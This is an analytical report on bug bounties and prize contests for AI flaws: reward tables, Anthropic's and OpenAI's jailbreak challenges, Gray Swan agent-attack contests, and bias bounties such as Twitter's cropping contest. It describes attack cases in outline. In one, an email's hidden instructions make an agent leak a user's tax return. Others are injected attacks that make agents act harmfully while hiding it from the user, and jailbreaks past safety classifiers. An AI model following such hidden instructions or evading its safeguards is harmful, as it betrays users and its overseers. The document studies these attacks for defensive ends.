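Top rewards are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In the first year of its AI bounties, which began in 2023, Google received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to mitigate the problem, a rate similar to that in Google's wider reward programme. If Google paid only for those roughly 23 reports, the average reward was a little over $2,000.

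OpenAI's safety payments may be smaller still. The Effective Altruism Forum essay reports that the safety programme had rewarded only six findings and that the average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. It dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before the public launch, so some of the six may come from an earlier phase. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but also considers low awareness and a reluctance to pay. Six awards are too few to show which explanation is right, especially as outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI rejected.

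### Pricing a leaked file and a rude answer

Suppose a tester hides instructions in an email. When a user asks an AI agent to summarise the inbox, the agent finds the user's tax return and sends it to the tester, without the user clicking anything else. The tester tries this on accounts they own, and it works 13 times out of 20. They write a clear report with a recording of the attack and suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before sending files to strangers.

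If the agent is OpenAI's, the report fits the Safety Bug Bounty because the attacker's text hijacks the victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information, and the attack's 65% success rate is above the 50% threshold. The highest reported reward is $7,500, for high-severity, consistently reproducible problems with clear recommended steps or mitigations. The tester could reasonably claim an amount near that, but OpenAI makes the final decision.

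Suppose the same attack works on consumer Copilot. It is critical under the 2024 severity table because it takes another user's data without any interaction beyond normal use of the product. A high-quality report of inference manipulation then earns $8,000. If Microsoft also accepts it as information disclosure, a separate category in its price list, the tester gets the higher award of $12,000.

Small changes to the attack affect the two awards differently. If the user has to click a link first, Microsoft lowers the severity rating to important and halves the award, to $4,000 or $6,000. If the attack works only eight times out of 20, it falls short of the 50% success rate OpenAI requires and may earn nothing from OpenAI. Microsoft publishes no minimum success rate and might still pay in full.

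The reward also depends on how the file leaks. If an ordinary bug in ChatGPT exposed the same tax return and OpenAI rated the bug critical, its security bounty could pay a base reward of up to $30,000, four times the top safety reward. The victim is harmed equally either way, but OpenAI may think that a server bug would expose more people or that engineers can fix it more reliably.

Another tester gets the chatbot to insult them in crude language by asking it to play a pirate, and this works every time. OpenAI won't pay for this however good the report is, because it lists jailbreaks that produce rude language among the things it won't pay for. Microsoft treats the answer as a content-related issue, which the tester can report on its research portal under "AI derived harm" but which normally earns no bounty either.

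### What vendors accept and what they pay

Piao and colleagues counted how often AI vendors' policies placed each kind of AI problem in or out of scope. The paper gives two different percentages for some categories, so the counts are more reliable than the percentages.

| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a model | 9 | 1 |
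| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accept problems that they describe by the security rule broken, such as one customer seeing another's data, but are much less likely to accept problems that they describe by what the model wrote. The row for harmful output combines offensive text with insecure output, so its ten acceptances don't mean that ten vendors would pay for offensive text alone.

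The numbers are small, and the written policies don't settle every case. Some vendors make exceptions for reports that demonstrate real harm, and the travel company Priceline reviews AI vulnerabilities case by case.

Piao and colleagues found public reward information for AI vulnerabilities in only 33 programmes. Twenty used the same reward table for AI flaws and all other bugs. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other bugs of comparable severity, often because they regarded their AI products as core assets. Four paid less, which the team thinks may reflect lower perceived impact or the ease of finding such flaws. No programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a traditional vulnerability.

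The single price table in those 20 programmes is simple, and it prices a leak by the harm to the victim, whatever the cause. But the table applies only to findings that pass the scope check, so a programme can pay the same rates for AI and ordinary bugs and still pay nothing for a jailbreak if jailbreaks are out of scope.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks and harmful content

Vendors in the survey gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was only the model's expected behaviour. Five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

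The argument about impact is strong for the rude pirate, because the tester asked for the insult, nobody else saw it, and anyone can write a similar one without help. Amazon makes a related point about hallucinations, which it considers a responsible AI issue with no clear effect on application security that it could verify. A company that paid for every false statement could receive thousands of reports a day and learn from most of them only that models make mistakes.

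Poor reproducibility is a weaker reason for a complete exclusion. OpenAI's 50% rule for agent attacks shows that a programme can set a minimum success rate and pay for attacks that meet it. A company could do the same for jailbreaks by specifying the questions, the number of tries and what counts as a harmful answer.

OpenAI's position on fixes has shifted somewhat. In 2023 it excluded model safety issues because they lacked a direct fix and took a great deal of research to investigate, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The safety bounty now pays for several listed AI problems, and flaws outside the list can qualify only if they have a clear fix.

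Google argues that users already have a better place to report bad content. SecurityWeek reported that all of Google's AI products have a built-in way to report it, and that Google wants reports to include the model, the context and other metadata. A button inside the product is a sensible way to collect thousands of examples of bad output, but it gives people little reason to spend a month looking for one that is hard to find.

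The main reply to all these arguments is that vendors exclude the problems the public worries about, as the large share of content-safety cases among reported incidents suggests. OpenAI accounted for 26% of company mentions in the misinformation cases, but treated such problems as strictly out of scope at the time.

A serious problem can still be a poor subject for a bounty. If anyone can get a chatbot to state a falsehood in five minutes, the developer learns little from another example. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and usage monitoring, and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm. They stop short of saying that vendors should bring these problems into bounty scope.

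The case for paying is much stronger when a jailbreak produces dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that developers should at least reward evidence that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A terrorist group would need only one successful attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted part of this argument, since both have offered prizes for universal jailbreaks on these subjects, though mostly to researchers they select.

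## What have prizes for breaking model safeguards produced?

In an ordinary bounty program, the developer pays for whatever flaws people find, and staff decide afterwards how serious each one is. With a prize for a universal jailbreak, the developer sets the task in advance, usually to get a model to answer a fixed list of forbidden questions with a single technique. Entrants know what counts before they start, and the developer doesn't have to decide what to pay for large numbers of trivial findings. Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan have all run contests for breaking safeguards, so the results here come from attacks on AI models rather than on ordinary software.

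### How a prize challenge works

Anthropic's contests test classifiers, which are separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous questions and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company looks in particular for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because a trick that works on only one would be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon without scientific training. That person would need detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

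They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which real steps are not, so the figure helps explain why Anthropic asks for every answer but doesn't estimate an attacker's real chance of success.

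The developer also needs a way to grade the answers. Anthropic asked its questions to a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, and used the replies to list the key facts for each question. A language model then compared each entrant's answers with that list. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average.

Most of these contests admit only people the developer has vetted. Anthropic says this lets it give entrants timely feedback, and the restriction also limits who sees the questions. Entrants usually sign a confidentiality agreement.

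This design limits what a bounty can find. A tester who gets dangerous help on a subject that isn't on the list may win nothing, even though the developer would very much want to know about it.

### Anthropic's private round in 2024

Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models when it announced a new round in the summer of 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The new round offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company had not yet released. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, including academics, professional testers and some newcomers.

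Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs and a participant survey, the team estimated that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task over two months, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's public summary gives a more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours.

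Entrants submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as the unrestricted model's, though nine did so for more than six questions. When the team required answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best entrant reached six across all their reports combined.

Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because it scaled rewards by the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of this paid for survey responses at $50 each.

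One report at first appeared to be universal. The team found that a fault in their setup of the system let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, so they did not count the report against the classifier. That is a fair judgement of the classifier, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. The discovery was arguably one of the most useful results of the round, since engineers could fix the fault directly.

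The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is too much for a public release. The round therefore showed that a very strict safeguard could hold for a few thousand hours, but not whether a usable one could.

### The public demo in February 2025

Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online and let anyone attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. Entrants had to get past eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough.

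Anthropic offered no prize money at the start of its eight-level jailbreak challenge. On 5 February, the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four entrants, three individuals and a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days.

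Anthropic judged that the team had a universal jailbreak and that one individual had a borderline one. The other two winners had answered everything but did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The company paid both announced prizes and added $25,000 for those two, who had qualified for neither, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total but doesn't mention that the money came late.

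The first success came three days after the prize offer. The money may have helped, but the entrants had also had three more days to learn from the grader, and the classifiers stayed the same all week. Anthropic did not publish daily figures for effort, which might show whether people joined or worked longer after 5 February.

The company counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently leaves out anyone who tried but didn't pass it.

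The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26% would have received a different result if graded again. Most people affected ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two entrants who had stopped one level short of the end.

Participants in the public demo found a universal jailbreak in fewer estimated hours than private testers had spent without finding one. But the demo used a different system, fewer questions and a grader that gave instant feedback, while most private entrants had only one retry. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the public is better at this work than vetted testers.

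### Anthropic's later rounds

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for an invite-only round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the safeguards, using results from this period. The first version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results probably include the May round. Entrants again had eight questions. The team called an attack high-risk if it got answers with at least half the detail of the unrestricted model's on more than five questions. The last column counts attacks that did so on all eight.

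| Version tested | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The paid attacks influenced the design. Entrants found weaknesses in the separate checks, and Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that reads each answer alongside the question. The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long background trial, so its result is far more relevant to real use than the 2024 result.

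The evidence that each version was safer than the last is weaker than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare high-risk attacks per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.0088 for the two-stage check to 0.0051 for the final version. If the final version had been no safer than the two-stage check, about 1.7 high-risk attacks would have been expected in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 48%. If it had been no safer than the oldest version, the chance would still have been about 12%.

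For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. It replaced four of the eight questions and let entrants practise on the old ones.

The bounty is now permanent. As of March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted testers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that produces detailed biological information. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Testers get free access to a copy of the latest guarded model and can submit reports at any time.

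Free access attracts some people who just want to use the model. When Cunningham and colleagues calculated attack rates, they left out anyone whose queries the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because those people might not have been attempting attacks.

### OpenAI's biology prizes

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened later, in July 2025, with ten biology and chemistry questions for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI might also give smaller awards for partial success.

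OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated those prizes in September and added the condition that the prompt must not trigger the company's moderation system. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The increase applied to both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, which stayed in scope until 27 July. In the new announcement, OpenAI no longer limits the reward to the first success, but it doesn't promise to pay for every later one.

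None of these announcements shows how many people took part, how long they worked, or whether anybody won. The higher reward could equally mean that nobody had managed it for $25,000 or that somebody had and OpenAI wanted to find more. All the rounds require entrants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so a winner may not be free to tell anyone.

The prizes may still have improved OpenAI's models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing and says it checks the model against jailbreaks found in earlier tests. Some of those jailbreaks could have come from the biology prizes, but outsiders cannot tell whether any did.

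### Gray Swan's contests for attacking agents

Gray Swan runs Arena, an online platform where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Its large contests mostly reward the number of successful attacks, so they produce thousands of examples, while a prize for a universal jailbreak might produce one or none.

The company held an agent contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break something. Automatic judges marked the entries quickly, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

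Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a document the agent had to read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a test for later models. Most models tested with them broke nearly all their rules within 10 to 100 attempts per rule.

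A later three-week contest dealt only with attacks hidden in outside material that an agent reads. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all cases, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

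The number of successes grew at a roughly steady rate for every model throughout the contest. If the entrants had been running out of working attacks, the rate should have slowed, so three weeks was not enough for 464 people to find most of them.

These success rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled people strongly influenced the results.

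Gray Swan shares the attacks on each company's models with that company and gives the full set to British and American government institutes. It has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The largest prize pool so far came with the platform's relaunch in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hidden-instruction attacks, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The targets included the software that runs agents in real products, which should make the results more realistic than those from the earlier simulations.

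More money may not bring in more people with the necessary skills. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best performers to do paid testing.

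### What entrants earned

There is enough information to calculate an average payment for four of the contests. The first row leaves out the survey money, and the Gray Swan figures rest on the assumption that the company paid out the whole prize pool.

| Contest | Money | Participants | Per participant | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private round, 2024 | about $92,000 | 183 active | about $500 | about $19 |
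| Anthropic, public demo, 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | about $160 | about $15 |
| Gray Swan, agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | about $86 | – |
| Gray Swan, hidden-instruction contest | $40,000 | 464 | about $86 | – |

Pay in the private round could have been from $12 to $28 an hour, because the hours worked are only estimated. Even $28 an hour is low pay for an experienced security tester.

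Hardly anybody earned the average. In the public demo, four winners shared all the prize money and the other 335 people got nothing. The winners of the later private rounds may have been paid very well. The four attacks that got all eight questions answered against Anthropic's oldest version took an average of 27 hours each, according to their finders. If each had earned the full $25,000, that would be over $900 an hour, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report individual awards.

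Gray Swan paid only about $2.80 per successful attack in the agent contest and $4.60 in the later one, excluding staff and computing costs. Many of those attacks were variations on each other, so the 62,000 successes represent fewer separate problems.

### Deciding whether to spend a month on a prize

Suppose the freelance tester who needs to earn a living from her work can spare a month, or 160 hours, and thinks she has a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in that time.

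If only the first success earns $25,000, she must also beat everybody else. Say she has an even chance of being first if she succeeds. Her expected earnings are then 0.2 × 0.5 × $25,000, which is $2,500, or about $16 an hour. She has a 90% chance of earning nothing. In a private contest she may not learn that somebody has already won, since OpenAI doesn't promise in its announcements to tell the other entrants.

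Suppose the contest has the same top reward but pays for every novel jailbreak on a sliding scale. Her 20% chance of complete success is worth $5,000 regardless of how the others do. If she also has a 40% chance of a partial result that pays $3,000, her expected earnings rise to $6,200, or about $39 an hour, and her chance of earning nothing falls to 40%. The probabilities are invented, but someone who relies on the income would probably prefer the second contest even if its top reward were somewhat lower.

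OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success make its prizes a little less risky than this. But OpenAI hasn't published the amounts, so she can't include them in her calculations.

A sliding scale can also lead people to stop early. Sharma and colleagues point out that entrants in the 2024 round were paid once an answer had half the detail of the unrestricted model's, and might have found stronger attacks if they had had more reason to continue. Anthropic's later bonus for detailed answers and its lower rates for narrow attacks were sensible responses.

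A prize paid only to the first finder has the opposite weakness, because other participants have little reason to keep looking once someone has claimed it. The developer may learn that one universal jailbreak exists without learning whether there are others.

### What it means when nobody wins

Companies naturally like to report that nobody broke their safeguards. How reassuring this is depends first of all on how hard people tried. If universal jailbreaks turn up on average once every T hours of work, the chance of finding none in H hours is:

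chance of no success = e^(−H/T)

Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues without finding a universal jailbreak. The formula gives a 5% chance of that if T is about 580 hours. The result is good evidence against a jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find, but it is quite compatible with one that takes 600. Ten people working full time would spend 600 hours in about a week and a half. If entrants had spent only 100 hours and found nothing, the result would be compatible with a jailbreak that takes 34 hours to find.

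The formula treats every hour as equally productive, but an expert may achieve far more in an hour than a beginner. For example, the bounty result for Anthropic's two-stage check would have been misleading on its own. Nobody in the bounty got all eight answers past the check, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

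The questions and the pass mark also affect whether anyone wins. In the 2024 round, over 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest, so one difficult question can keep a prize unclaimed even when the model answers most of the others. But some passing answers in that round earned their marks more for length than for dangerous content. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than their marks implied.

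People still disagree about what counts as a jailbreak after a model is released. In June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the model hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a claim against its own product. It has since published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could make such disputes easier to settle if outsiders can apply it.

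In some respects these contests test a model more severely than real attackers would. Anthropic told its 2024 entrants how the safeguards worked, and the public demo's grader confirmed every correct answer, whereas a criminal would have to test a recipe by following it. In normal use, the company could also investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response, but it made no such updates during the demo. If entrants fail to win after thousands of hours under those conditions, that is some evidence that the safeguards work.

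OpenAI's biology prizes don't yet provide even that much reassurance. Outsiders can't apply the formula because they don't know the number of hours spent, the entrants' skills or the results.

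## Can a bounty cover bias and other harms that have no clear pass mark?

A developer can offer a prize for a universal jailbreak because it can write down the forbidden questions and the passing answers beforehand. Bias is harder to define in advance. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot tells 90% of men who describe a persistent headache to see a doctor, but only 80% of women who use the same words. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, so a customer who sees only one has nothing to report. A tester who asks 20 times as a man and 20 times as a woman would expect a gap of two answers, which could easily be chance. With 100 tries each, the expected gap is ten answers, about twice the typical chance difference, which is only just convincing.

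Staff would then have to decide how serious the gap is, and a severity table written for security bugs would be little help. They would need to know how many people ask about headaches, how many follow the advice, and which rate is closer to what a doctor would recommend. The chatbot may be sending too many men to the doctor. There is also no single fix, since retraining might close the gap for headaches and open one for back pain.

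False statements raise a similar problem. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that language models had invented. The mistakes harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, even though nobody had attacked the models. A developer could treat such mistakes as part of the model's known failure rate, or as a deeper problem that it should warn people about.

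Outside help may be especially useful for problems like these. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes discrete bugs, which are fairly simple to fix, from complex safety challenges that developers do not understand well. Seger and colleagues think a large pool of contributors will be instrumental in exploring these challenges. Companies also find them the hardest to price.

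Some companies extended their bounties beyond security before chatbots became popular. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, lists programmes at Google and Facebook for reports of data abuse, and one at Rockstar Games for systematic errors in the software that flags cheating players. The group found that no clear best practices had emerged.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

In September 2020, a PhD student posted that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. The software used a saliency model, trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people will look first in a picture. Twitter's own study confirmed the bias, and in May 2021 the company began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped.

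Twitter then invited outsiders to look for harms that its study had missed. It shared the model and code and, between 30 July and 6 August, accepted entries from anyone with a HackerOne account (Twitter, 2021). It called the contest a one-off and kept it separate from its security bounty, where staff would close any bias report as "Not Applicable".

Twitter assigned points to different types of harm and then adjusted the total for factors such as the number of people affected and the clarity of the report. An entrant's own calculation gives a good idea of how this worked. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested the software on photographs of homes and possessions from families with very different incomes. It tended to focus on poorer families' rooms but on richer families' belongings. She gave herself 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure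 and 8 for reputational harm, 63 in all. She then added up five factors, for damage, affected users, likelihood, justification and clarity, and multiplied:

63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 396.9

If the judges used the same formula, entrants had a strong incentive to claim as many types of harm as they could. The 8 points for reputational harm added about 50 to Verő's total, while a clarity factor of 1.5 instead of 1.0 added only about 32. Yet reputational harm is arguably the weakest part of her case, because it is hard to say how much a badly cropped photo of a cluttered room hurts the family who live there.

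The Algorithmic Justice League praised much of the scoring but objected to awarding extra points to harms that affect more people. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that this would discourage work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm. Security teams can usually count affected accounts without this problem.

The review was hectic. According to Tech Brew, Twitter had eight entries on the last evening and four times as many, or about 32, the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before passing them to four judges, including Twitter's head of security. Although there were few entries, each could be a small research project with its own data and code. The judges disagreed, and some staff were passionate about entries that were not going to win. The team hurriedly added honourable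 mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

Twitter paid $7,000 in total. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* lists prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three places, plus $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries. Bogdan Kulynych won first prize by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the model scored them higher when they were slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the second-placed entry showed the model rarely picked out people with white hair, and the third showed it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. The innovation prize went to a test showing that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin. The most generalisable entry was closer to an ordinary exploit, because it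 showed that anyone could avoid the crop by adding a border to the image.

These are specific and useful findings for $7,000. But the contest didn't cause Twitter to end most cropping, because the company had started doing so months earlier. After the contest, Twitter said it would use the scoring rules in its internal risk assessments and continue moving away from the model. The findings may have been more useful to other companies, because saliency models are common and Twitter had trained its own on public data.

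Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, hoped to make the contest a permanent programme but acknowledged that this would take a lot of investment. A permanent programme would also have brought more bad publicity. NBC News covered the results under a headline calling the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, which gave the company little encouragement to keep volunteering for such tests. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, thought the contest mostly revealed "the impotence of regulators".

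### OpenAI's ChatGPT feedback contest

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it invited users to enter a contest by reporting problematic answers. It was particularly interested in harm that could occur in ordinary use, without anyone trying to trick the model. Under the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), judges would weigh three criteria equally: whether the feedback improved OpenAI's understanding of such harms, whether it was novel or improved understanding of the system, and whether it suggested new ways to gather feedback from more people.

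None of these criteria measures severity or requires the entrant to repeat a test, so someone could win with a good idea about a risk even if they had seen the bad answer only once. That makes sense for a company that has just released an unfamiliar product and wants to know where to look for problems, but the winning entries wouldn't necessarily show how common each one was.

Seger and colleagues report that the contest attracted over 1,500 submissions with little publicity, and that its prizes totaled $20,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The official rules, however, provided for at most twenty prizes of $500, or $10,000 in total, and entrants could not exchange the credits for cash. The rules did allow OpenAI to substitute something more valuable, but the $20,000 figure may be a mistake.

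Three OpenAI employees had all of January to score the submissions. Spending five minutes on each of 1,500 submissions would take each judge 125 hours, or just over three working weeks. Five minutes is probably enough to recognise a familiar complaint, but not to test whether a bias appears across hundreds of prompts.

Despite all this reading, the contest seems to have turned up little that OpenAI's internal testers had not already found. This may be partly because the entrants were ordinary users in ChatGPT's first month, who were likely to run into the most common failures. OpenAI did learn which attacks people tried most often, and something about running public exercises. It might have learned just as much from the free feedback button already in the product.

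### Flaw reports at DEF CON

In August 2024, an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, came closer to giving diffuse harms a pass mark. The organisers wrote a model card for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describing what the model was for and how well it performed. They deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. Participants looked for behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To win money, they had to show that the problem was important, that their evidence supported it and that it contradicted the documentation.

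This makes the judge's job easier. If the pharmacy promised in its model card that men and women would get the same advice, a judge could check the headache results against that promise without deciding how much bias is acceptable in general.

Over two days in 2024, 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. An earlier event in the series let people collect points on set challenges. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 6,384 submissions from 2,244 users at that event, about seven times as many per person as in 2024. The 2024 reports took more work because each had to make an argument.

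They also took more work to judge. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, made the decisions with help from outside specialists and volunteers. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. The panel first made quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known failure rather than a systematic flaw.

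During the first day, the panel introduced two bounties, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic problem. People quickly realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required proof of a more general failure.

One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later change. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to collect broader evidence and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 awards and the later, stricter rule. Although he is only one example, his experience is a good argument for small payments with a limit.

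The paper doesn't give the number of accepted reports. If his $1,000 was the only bonus and every other award was $50 or $500, the remaining $6,400 would have paid for between 20 and 110 awards. The acceptance rate could therefore have been from 10% to 55%.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Participants had no tool for marking each answer as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues consider such a tool the most valuable feature to add. A bias report may depend on hundreds of these judgements, and a reviewer needs to see how the reporter made them.

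Some disputes were about values or specialist facts. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the law and customs of their country. The panel consulted legal experts and checked whether chemical formulas were dangerous. McGregor and colleagues expect more varied reports from a wider public, and suggest that developers rule out uses they have no qualified reviewers for.

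The panel also found that it had misunderstood the system being tested. OLMo was paired with a separate safety filter, WildGuard, but when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. Some reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models.

OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and a policy researcher showed that the model readily gave it, some of it wrong. The panel changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues claim that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistakes. That seems optimistic, because the model still gives the advice and many users never read a model card. A standard based on documentation also lets a company avoid paying for reports of bias by promising very little.

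### Contests, grants and incident databases

The three trials differed greatly in how much money was available for each report.

| Contest | Judges | Reports | Prize money | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | One Twitter executive and three outsiders | about 32 | $7,000 | about $220 |
| ChatGPT feedback, 2022–23 | Three OpenAI employees | over 1,500 | $10,000 or $20,000 in credits | under $7 or $14 |
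| DEF CON, 2024 | The developer's staff and partners | 200 | $7,400 | $37 |

The main advantage of a contest is that judges can compare entries with one another. They can decide whether the evidence of a bias against white hair is better than the evidence about Arabic script without setting a dollar value on either. The sponsor also knows the maximum cost and can schedule reviewers for when the entries arrive. Staff running a standing bounty would have to price each finding as it came in and defend the amount to people who had received less for something similar.

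But a short contest favours findings that someone can demonstrate quickly. Verő had time to test only 31 of the 1,046 topics in her photograph collection, and called her results preliminary. The contest also pays nothing to a researcher who spends the week on a careful test and finds no bias, even though that result would be useful. A research grant pays for the work whatever the result, and can cover the months needed to collect representative data.

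An incident database can record that a lawyer cited invented cases in a court filing without anyone having to prove how often the model makes them up, and a series of similar entries may show researchers what to study. But admitting to incidents could damage a developer's reputation while its competitors stay silent, so *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* suggests anonymous reports to a trusted third party until regulators require disclosure. It keeps incident sharing separate from bounties for bias and safety, and leaves developers responsible for finding problems before release.

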